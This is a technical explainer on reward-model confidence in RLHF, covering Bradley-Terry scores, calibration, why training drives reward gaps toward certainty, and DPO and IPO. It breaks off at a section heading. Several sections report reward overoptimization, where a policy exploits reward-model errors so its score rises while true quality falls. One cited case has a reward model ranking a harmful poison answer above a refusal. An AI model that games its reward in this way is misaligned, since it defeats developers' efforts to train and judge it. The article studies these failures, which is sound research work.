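# Should a reward model ever be certain that one response is better?

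## What does a reward model's score say about its confidence?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called a score. The score should be higher for responses people would like more. Language model developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that turns a network built to continue text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. This training produces far more responses than people could grade, so people judge a sample and the reward model scores the rest.

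The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behavior. One network learned a reward function from the answers while another learned to earn that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviors for which a reward is hard to write by hand, such as a backflip. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text.

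*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases usually involved in training a language model with a reward model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask annotators which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they train a language model, called the policy, to earn high reward, starting from the fine-tuned model, which is called the reference policy. Developers can also use the scores without further training through best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

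The difference between two responses' scores implies a probability that people prefer one to the other. Whether that probability should ever be close to 1 depends on exactly which event it describes.

### From comparisons to probabilities

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one won. Nobody assigns a grade. To get scores out of wins and losses, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

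P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points predicting how often one player beats another. A reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

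| Reward gap | Probability that A wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99 to 1 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | about 990 to 1 |

Each extra point in the score gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. But the probability can't exceed 100%, so once the gap is large, widening it further barely changes the probability. This is called saturation.

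Only the gap between scores for responses to the same prompt has meaning. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 7.3 is therefore uninformative by itself, as is a comparison between scores for different prompts. Rescaling the scores, however, does change the probabilities. Halving every score preserves the order of the responses but reduces a gap of 4.6 to 2.3, which lowers the probability from 99% to 91%. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before training the policy. This is sensible for stable training, but the gap then no longer translates directly into a probability.

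To fit the scores, developers minimize the log loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, a gap of 0 costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Minimizing the average over all pairs amounts to choosing the scores under which the recorded verdicts are most probable.

Reward modeling uses the Bradley-Terry model differently than sport does. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so it has no win rate. A 99% probability for a pair is extrapolated from other prompts and responses with similar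 features, and no one has checked it by asking a hundred people about that pair.

Sun and colleagues also explain that, on the usual reading, the probability comes from drawing an annotator at random from a population. This reading assumes that each annotator has a fixed opinion about the pair, made up of a value common to everyone plus a personal bias. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results, and 73% means that 73% of annotators would choose A. The formula can also be derived in other ways, including one in which the randomness lies in each individual comparison, so the mathematics alone does not determine what the probability means.

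Christiano and colleagues added to the standard loss an assumption that the human has a 10% chance of answering at random. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate even when one option is far better. Since half of the random answers would favor the worse option, the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%, although the gap between the two scores can still grow.

### What "better" can mean

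Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a reward model has learned this exactly. How confident should it be that A is better?

If "better" means that the next annotator will choose A, the probability that A is better is 60%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4. If it means that most people would choose A, the probability is close to 100%, because 60% is a majority and the model has the share right. The probability that a majority of a panel chooses A lies between these values: about 68% for five independent annotators and about 98% for 101. The probability for a particular person whose earlier choices are known may be different again. Sun and colleagues describe a reading in which each annotator has a settled opinion, so a 60/40 split can consist entirely of people who would never change their answer.

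The prediction with the lower log loss on this pair depends on which labels are used. With labels from single annotators, a prediction of 99% for A has an average loss of 1.85, while a prediction of 60% has 0.67. With the majority label, which is always A, the 99% prediction does better, with a loss of 0.01 against 0.51. A developer who trains on majority votes is therefore training the model to be nearly certain about the majority's choice, and its scores will be misleading if someone later reads them as forecasts of what a user would pick.

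*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the standard measure of calibration error can penalize a predictor that matches human judgments exactly. The paper uses a language task in which 100 people had judged how one sentence relates to another, and builds a predictor that outputs the exact human vote shares for every item. This predictor always agreed with the majority label, but its average confidence was only about 75%, so its calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, was right 74% of the time and had a lower error of 0.14. Baan and colleagues conclude that calibration to the majority label makes no sense where people really disagree. I would draw a narrower lesson for reward models from this one task: the measure is sound once the event being predicted is specified, but a vote share is the probability that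 a randomly chosen person picks a label, not the probability that most people do.

"Better" can also mean correct, as with a sum, a date or a piece of code that either runs or fails. In these cases, vote shares tend to be underconfident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with the true answers in 39 datasets of human labels and found that, on average, the majority was right more often than its share of the vote suggested. On 800 items with ten human judgments each, the calibration error of the vote share was 16.9 percentage points. The majority does better than its vote share because independent mistakes cancel out. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns that this holds in some domains and fails in others. If annotators share a misconception, or all favor the longer answer, more votes only increase confidence in the wrong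 answer. For a poem or a piece of advice, there may be no correct answer.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. We can test a reward model the same way, by taking all pairs in which it gives one response about an 80% probability of winning and counting how often that response wins.

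The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Ten pairs are enough to show the arithmetic. Say a reward model gives its favorite a 90% chance in five pairs and a 60% chance in the other five, and annotators choose the favorite three times out of five in each group. The 90% bin is off by 30 points and the 60% bin by none:

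ECE = (5/10 × 0.30) + (5/10 × 0.00) = 0.15

With only five pairs in each bin, one changed verdict moves the observed frequency by 20 percentage points, so a reliable measurement needs far more data. The choice of bins also affects the result, as Pavlovic shows, and predictions from modern networks tend to cluster in the top few bins.

Suppose a second reward model picks the same ten favorites but gives each of them 60%. Its ECE is zero, although it is right exactly as often as the first. A model that assigns every response the same score gives 50% to every pair. Its ECE is also zero if each pair is counted in both orders, as *RewardUQ* (2026) recommends for preference data, because the observed frequency is then 50% by construction. So a model can be calibrated even if it can't tell which response is better. A ceiling on confidence doesn't guarantee calibration, since the first model never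 went above 90% and was still badly overconfident.

### Disagreement and ignorance

There are two reasons a reward model might give one response a 50% chance of being preferred over another. People may be evenly split over the pair, which is disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may have too little relevant data to predict what people would choose, which is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). More training data reduces ignorance but not disagreement, which the model can only learn to estimate more precisely.

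A single score gap doesn't show whether a reward model's uncertainty comes from disagreement among people or from its own ignorance, but comparing several models trained on the same task can. Suppose two models both predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first response. Both predict that people are split, so all of the outcome's variance, 0.25, comes from disagreement among people. If one model predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average and the total variance are the same, but each model predicts near-unanimity and they differ on which response people will prefer. About 0.20 of the variance then comes from the difference between the models, which is ignorance, and about 0.05 from the split that each model predicts.

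*RewardUQ*, a framework for comparing such methods, attaches an interval to each score. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, a standard reward model predicts an 88% chance that A is better. But if each score could be off by 1 in either direction, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the probability anywhere from 50% to 98%. Standard reward models give only the 88%. Leaving out the range matters most for unusual responses, because the reward model's training data contain little about them and a policy can produce many of them during training.

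### Optimizing against the score

If developers trained a policy on the score alone, it could drift toward any text that scores well, including text that does so only because of the reward model's errors. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. Ziegler and colleagues justified the penalty as a way to preserve variety, keep the text coherent, and hold the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this objective as typical of RLHF.

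The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(score / β). Z(x) cancels when two responses are compared, so the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(gap / β), which again depends only on the gap between the scores and not on the scores themselves. With β equal to 1, a gap of 2 makes A 7.4 times as likely relative to B as it was before, the same figure as the odds in the table.

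Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the ratio of policy to reference probabilities, then trains the policy on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. There is no separate reward model, but the policy still contains an implicit reward, which gives a reward gap and a preference probability for every pair.

The penalty addresses overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early example, in which policies were trained to write summaries and people judged them. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them increasingly less than the reward model predicted, until its scores ran opposite to human preferences.

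Human judgments are too expensive for mapping the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

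The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve gain = d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

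Part of the shortfall arises because selecting for high proxy scores favors responses that scored well by luck. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Such noise would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. A fall requires worse errors, such as ones that become more common among the highest-scoring responses.

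The gold model supplied hard labels, which marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the difference. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. When they drew labels at random from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the hard labels. The gold model's scores therefore gave the winner only about a two-thirds chance on average, but the hard labels recorded every win as certain.

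Gao and colleagues knew that their labels left the proxies miscalibrated. After the experiments, they corrected for this by rescaling the proxy scores to fit soft labels, which keep the gold model's probabilities. The correction did not change the outcome for best-of-n, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes the probabilities calculated from them but not which response scores highest.

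## Why does training push reward gaps toward certainty?

A hard label sets a target probability of 1, which no finite reward gap can reach, so training with the log loss keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

### The gradient of a single verdict

Write d for the gap r(winner) − r(loser). The loss on the pair is −log σ(d), and its derivative with respect to the gap is

∂loss/∂d = −(1 − σ(d)) = −1 / (1 + exp(d))

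The size of this derivative equals the probability that the model assigns to the losing response. It falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.001 at a gap of 6.9, but it never reaches zero, and its sign never changes. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so every step widens the gap. The loss has no minimum at any finite gap and approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity.

The gap grows slowly. If gradient descent adjusts the gap directly, starting from 0 with a step size of 1, the gap is about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The implied probabilities are 91%, 99% and 99.9%. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 2.3 to the gap.

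Conflicting labels on the same pair would keep the reward gap from growing without limit. If a share p of the labels favor A, the average derivative of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when the model's probability for A equals p. The gap settles at 0.4 if 60 out of 100 votes favor A, and at 4.6 if 99 do. If all 100 do, the optimal gap is infinite. The same is true when a pair has only one label, however close the two responses really are. Most preference data have one label per pair. They also contain far fewer comparisons than it takes to estimate N separate scores from random pairs, which Sun and colleagues put at no fewer than the order of N log N.

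### One unlucky comparison

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much harm one such label can do. It starts with a tabular model, which stores a separate score for each option instead of computing scores with a neural network. The setting is a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which an agent chooses among options, called arms, with different rewards. The arms can stand for three responses to one prompt.

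Arms 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one of arms 1 and 3.

Arm 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, and the fitted gap has a standard error of about 0.07 around the true value of 1. With the single comparison, the true gap is also 1, but the fitted gap is always infinite. It is plus infinity if arm 1 wins, which has probability 0.73, and minus infinity if arm 3 wins, which has probability 0.27. If arm 3 wins, the order is also reversed, so a policy that picks the highest score chooses arm 3 and earns 0 instead of 1.

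More data would fix this if it covered every pair. Zhu and colleagues note that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, as long as each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed. But for any dataset size above 500, they can construct a problem with three arms, one of them very rare, where training can fail badly. With a probability of at least 9%, the expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. This bound multiplies the chance that the rare arm appears exactly once, which is at least 36%, by the chance that it then wins, which is more than 26%. Extra rare arms make the failure more likely. If ten arms had each been compared with arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them had won by luck would be 96%.

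### Changing the labels during training

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, lets the labels move as well as the scores:

1. Give each recorded winner a label of 1, as usual.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, on the current labels.
3. Compute the model's probability for each training pair and move the label part of the way toward it: new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted probability.
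4. Go back to step 2 with the new labels.

In the neural-network experiments, β was 0.7. If the model gives the winning response a 60% chance of being preferred after the first epoch, its label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72. If the prediction rises to 65% after the second epoch, the label falls again, to 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67. Because the label moves toward the prediction, training on the pair stops pushing the reward gap toward infinity.

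How well this works depends on whether the scores or the labels change faster. In a tabular model, the scores for a pair that makes up much of the data change quickly, so the gap settles near the value that matches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. The scores for a rare pair change slowly, so its labels drift toward 50% first and its gap stays close to where it started. In the three-armed example, arm 1's score rises because of its many wins over arm 2, while arm 3's score barely changes. Arm 1 therefore ends up with the highest score even if it lost its only comparison with arm 3.

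The weakness is that training has to stop at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the procedure has only one resting point, where every gap is zero and every label is 50%. The gaps pass near their correct values on the way there, and choosing the two step sizes well keeps them near those values for longer. A variant with a resting point at the true gaps did worse in preliminary experiments.

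Zhu and colleagues first tested smoothing on bandits with 10 and 20 arms, using just 60 comparisons. Under ordinary training, the loss measured over all pairs eventually rose. It also rose for a more cautious method that subtracts a margin from the scores of rarely compared arms. With smoothing, the loss fell until it leveled off. These results come from one random seed, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward a policy reaches in this setting depends heavily on the sample.

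In the second test, Zhu and colleagues trained neural reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues from Bai and colleagues. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and drew each label at random from that model's Bradley-Terry probabilities. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while smoothing kept lowering the loss on test pairs. They then trained a policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

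Ordinary training also used its best checkpoint, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the difference. With smoothing, Zhu and colleagues found it useful to restore the best checkpoint after every epoch, because a bad set of labels could damage the model. The only noise in this test's labels was random. Zhu and colleagues accept that bias may also contribute to overoptimization, and I see no reason to expect smoothing to remove an error that most annotators share, since their labels would agree.

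### Small errors near certainty

Even finite reward gaps cause problems when they are large. As the gap on a correctly ranked pair grows from 3.9 to 9.2, the predicted probability rises from 98% to 99.99%, but the loss falls by only 0.02. Training therefore does little to determine where in this range the gap ends up. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) works out the consequences for pairs that nobody has compared.

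Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A and B is the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B, and adding gaps multiplies the odds. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time, and the data contain no comparison of A with B. Two models learn the C–B probability exactly, but each is off by about one percentage point on the A–C probability.

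| | A over C | C over B | Implied: A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.99 (99 to 1) | 0.02 (1 to 49) | 0.67 |
| First model | 0.9999 (9,999 to 1) | 0.02 (1 to 49) | 0.995 |
| Second model | 0.9801 (49 to 1) | 0.02 (1 to 49) | 0.50 |

The paper reports a probability of 0.96 for the first model, but the paper's formula gives odds of 9,999/49, or about 204 to 1, which is 99.5%. The correction strengthens the example because it widens the gap between two models that look nearly identical on the training pairs. One makes A a near-certain winner, while the other gives it about an even chance.

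This result follows from the mathematics of Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it holds for both tabular models and neural networks. The effect does come from describing the models by their probabilities. Their scores for A differ by 5.3 points, which is bound to matter for some comparison. But when A has beaten C, that difference barely changes the training loss, so the random seed or the length of training can determine it.

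Xu and Kankanhalli found a case in a real reward model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. The model gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 99.93% chance of beating a long, harmful answer. When they added a sentence in which the assistant hesitates to tell, that chance fell to 98.20%. But against a shorter harmful answer, which suggested "cordials or poisonous herbs", the original reply had a 95% chance and the longer refusal only 44%. Although the added sentence lowered the first probability by less than two percentage points, it lowered the reply's score by more than three points, enough to put a refusal below a harmful answer.

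Such extreme probabilities are common in some models and rare in others. Across 8,552 test pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the Nvidia model assigned a probability of 99% or more to the response annotators had chosen in 1,795 cases, compared with 167 for a much smaller model from OpenAssistant. But when the Nvidia model gave one response at least a 90% chance, annotators had chosen the other response in 31% of cases, compared with 6% for the small model.

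Xu and Kankanhalli also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In the data, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The second animal's win rate over the third varied from 0 to 100% across training runs, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference between the first and third jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the preference changed gradually. Not every jump occurred where the formula predicts one, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute the mismatches to biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization.

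### What keeps gaps finite

The most basic reason real reward models don't produce infinite scores is that they compute every score from features of the text, using weights that all pairs share. In the simplest version that Sun and colleagues describe, the model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. Suppose politeness is the only feature, and the polite response wins 80 of 100 comparisons. The fitted gap between a polite and a rude response is log 4, or about 1.4. Each pair has only one label, but because all the pairs share the same politeness weight, the 20 losses keep the gap finite, just as conflicting labels on a single pair would.

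This protection lasts only as long as the features can't separate all the winners from all the losers. Once some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up the scores lowers the loss on every pair, so the gaps can grow without limit again. A large network can reach this point by memorizing individual pairs, given enough passes through the data.

Developers therefore often train for a single epoch. Zhu and colleagues trace the practice to a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who observed that the loss on held-out pairs can rise after the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the tabular case suggests why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. This limits the influence of rare comparisons, but it makes the score depend on how often an arm appeared as well as how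 good it is. In the three-armed example, arm 1 gets about +461 and arm 3 at most +1, so a lucky win can't put arm 3 first. But arm 2 gets about −462, although it is exactly as good as arm 3.

Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights toward zero at every step, works because the push from a well-ranked pair is so weak. Its effect on any one gap is indirect, but a penalty applied to the gap itself shows the mechanism. Add (λ/2)·d² to the loss on one pair, and the best gap solves

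1 / (1 + exp(d)) = λ · d

The gap stops at 1.6 (a probability of 84%) when λ is 0.1, at 3.4 (97%) when λ is 0.01, and at 5.2 (99.5%) when λ is 0.001. The annotator's single verdict determines the gap's direction, but its size depends on the developer's choice of λ, so the resulting probability doesn't measure how many people would agree.

Statisticians get a similar effect in tabular models by adding invented comparisons. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes giving each competitor one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary opponent whose score is fixed at zero. For small scores, this is nearly the same as penalizing the squared score. In the unlucky version of the three-armed example, adding these games would shrink the gap from minus infinity to about −0.6. Arm 3's estimated chance of beating arm 1 would fall from 100%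 to 65%, but arm 3 would still wrongly rank first, so a policy that only maximizes the score would make the same mistake.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) makes the optimum finite by starting with a distribution over possible values of the preference probability and penalizing the model for moving away from it. If all values start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best estimate of the probability after one win is 2/3, a reward gap of 0.69. Cutting the weight to 0.1 raises the estimate to 11/12. The paper describes this as a guarantee against overoptimization, but the theorem covers only a single pair whose outputs the optimizer can set freely, and it rules out an infinite gap but not a wrong one. Label smoothing, which slightly lowers the target of 1, also makes the optimum finite.

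### What grows inside the network

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small linear layer, called the head, to a language model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The head turns the network's final hidden state, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, into a single number, the reward. The reward gap between two responses can therefore grow in three ways: the head's weights can get larger, the two hidden states can move apart, or the difference between them can line up better with the head's weights.

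*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of the reward head's weight vector and the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The length stayed close to 1, its starting value. The distance increased throughout training, and its distribution developed a long tail of very large values.

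The gradients explain why training changes the hidden states more than the head. The head's gradient has size σ(−d) · ‖h(winner) − h(loser)‖, the prediction error times the distance between the hidden states. The error is large early in training, when the hidden states are close together, and small by the time they are far apart, so the product never gets large enough to change the head much. Every pair pushes its two hidden states equally in opposite directions along the head's direction, however close together they are. If this account is right, weight decay on the head alone would do little, since the growth happens in the hidden states.

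The same formula affects which pairs the network learns from. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) compared pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient was larger when the hidden states were farther apart. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different hidden states, so they can produce a large update even if the model already ranks them correctly. The update is small for working code and a copy with one fatal bug, even if the model ranks them wrongly, because their hidden states are almost the same. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, improved accuracy on the reasoning questions of the benchmark RewardBench by more than 5%. These findings suggest that a wide reward gap may partly reflect how different the two responses' hidden states are, as well as how strongly people prefer one response.

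Hong and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs labeled by a stronger reward model, then checked how well the rankings carried over to new prompts and to responses from unfamiliar language models. A loss that pushed scores apart harder than the standard one did consistently worse, while one that stopped pushing once the gap reached a set margin sometimes did better. Dividing the scores by their overall size, which removes magnitude, did worse in every test. Runaway growth therefore seems to hurt, but the size of a score also carries useful information.

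The best results came from a penalty that Hong and colleagues call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, but how it works is less clear. The formula in the paper penalizes the square of the average score in a batch, so a pair scored +50 and −50 would go unpenalized. The gradient they derive is for a different penalty, on the square of each individual score, and only that version would limit large gaps directly.

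With 8-billion-parameter models, the strongest setting of the penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy. When they trained a policy using a milder setting, its answers were about 40% shorter than with the standard reward model, and its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a related penalty that centers scores on zero but left it out of the final recipe.

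## What does a near-certain gap do to the policy?

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference odds of response A against response B by exp(gap / β). Since exp(gap) is also the odds that people prefer A to B,

policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

A β of 1 leaves the preference odds unchanged. A β of 0.5 squares them, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power.

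### One wrong ranking

Suppose a bad response has reference odds of 1 to 10,000 against a good one, and the reward model wrongly gives the bad one the higher score. If the score gap implies a 90% chance that people prefer the bad response, the preference odds are 9 to 1, and with β = 0.5 the policy's odds rise by a factor of 9², or 81. The bad response still gets less than 1% of the two responses' combined probability. If the gap implies a 99.9% chance, the factor is 999², or about a million, and the bad response gets 99%.

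| Implied probability that the bad response wins | Its share at β = 1 | at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.015% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.8% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 49% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% | 99% | over 99.99% |

A cap on confidence that protects at one penalty may therefore fail at a smaller one. To keep the bad response's probability below 1%, the cap can be as high as 99% when β is 1, but it must fall to 91% when β is 0.5, 61% at 0.1 and 56% at 0.05. The Bayesian objective of Hong and colleagues, with a weight of 0.1, stops at a confidence of 11/12 for a pair with one label. That limits the factor to 121 when β is 0.5, which leaves the bad response with a probability of 1.2%, but the factor is 26 billion when β is 0.1.

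### When the preference is certain

At an implied probability of 1, the penalty stops working altogether. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show this with a family of objectives that contains both ordinary RLHF and DPO. Each objective maximizes

average of Ψ(probability that the response beats a comparison response) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

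where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to the log odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). The log odds have no upper limit, and they reward tiny gains near certainty as much as large gains in the middle. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% earns one point, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite. Dividing it by β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces B, however large β is and however common B was under the reference policy. A few labels that happen to agree have the same effect, even if a fifth of people would have chosen B.

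Ordinary RLHF suffers less from this than the formula suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this is because the reward model underfits its labels. In theory it should fit infinite gaps, but developers regularize it, so the gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. On this account, ordinary RLHF is stable partly because of this underfitting, while DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

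### A finite target

The alternative that they propose, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. Since a probability can't exceed 1, neither can the reward. Like DPO, IPO trains directly on preference pairs, with the loss

loss = ( log[π(winner) / π(loser)] − log[π_ref(winner) / π_ref(loser)] − 1/(2β) )²

The first two terms together measure how far the policy has shifted the log odds of the pair from the reference policy. The loss is zero when this shift is exactly 1/(2β), and overshooting increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

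When labels on an isolated pair conflict, IPO's target shrinks in proportion to the share of annotators in the minority. If a share p of annotators chose A, the best policy is the same as if the reward gap were p − ½. A 60% majority gives a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.4 under Bradley-Terry. A 99% majority gives 0.49 compared with 4.6, and a unanimous vote gives 0.5 compared with infinity.

Suppose the only label on the pair from the earlier example wrongly favors the bad response. With β at 0.5, IPO multiplies the odds of the bad response by 2.7, which brings its probability to 0.03%. With β at 0.1, the factor is 148 and the probability is 1.5%. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 69%. A finite target keeps the policy safe at smaller penalties than the log odds do, but the policy still comes to favor the bad response when β is small enough.

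The same restraint applies when the label is correct. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair incorrectly if the reference policy favored the losing response by more than 1/(2β) in log odds. If the example is reversed, so that the good response is the rare one and the label is correct, IPO needs a β below about 0.054 to make the good response more likely than the bad one.

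IPO also constrains the policy less than its formula may suggest. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities could fall a thousandfold without changing the loss, and the lost probability would go to responses that nobody compared. The proof that IPO has a single best policy therefore assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce.

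The original tests of IPO used toy problems. In one, each pair of three options was compared once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. The policy trained with DPO learned to always choose the top option at every β tried, whereas the policy trained with IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, compared IPO and DPO on language models in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They trained 770-million-parameter summarizers on pairs drawn from the current policy, using the best β for each method. IPO's summaries beat DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons judged by a language model, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across runs.

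IPO probably didn't win because it avoids infinite gaps. The labels in this experiment were probabilities from a trained preference model, so DPO also had a finite target unless the model was completely certain. A third method, SLiC, stops pushing a pair apart once the gap reaches a set margin, but it only matched DPO. Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO and DPO behaved very similarly at small penalties, and that IPO's results worsened faster as the penalty grew. Some of that is due to scale. For pairs near 50%, the log odds change four times as fast as the probability, so the same β restrains IPO about four times as strongly.

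### A penalty that grows faster

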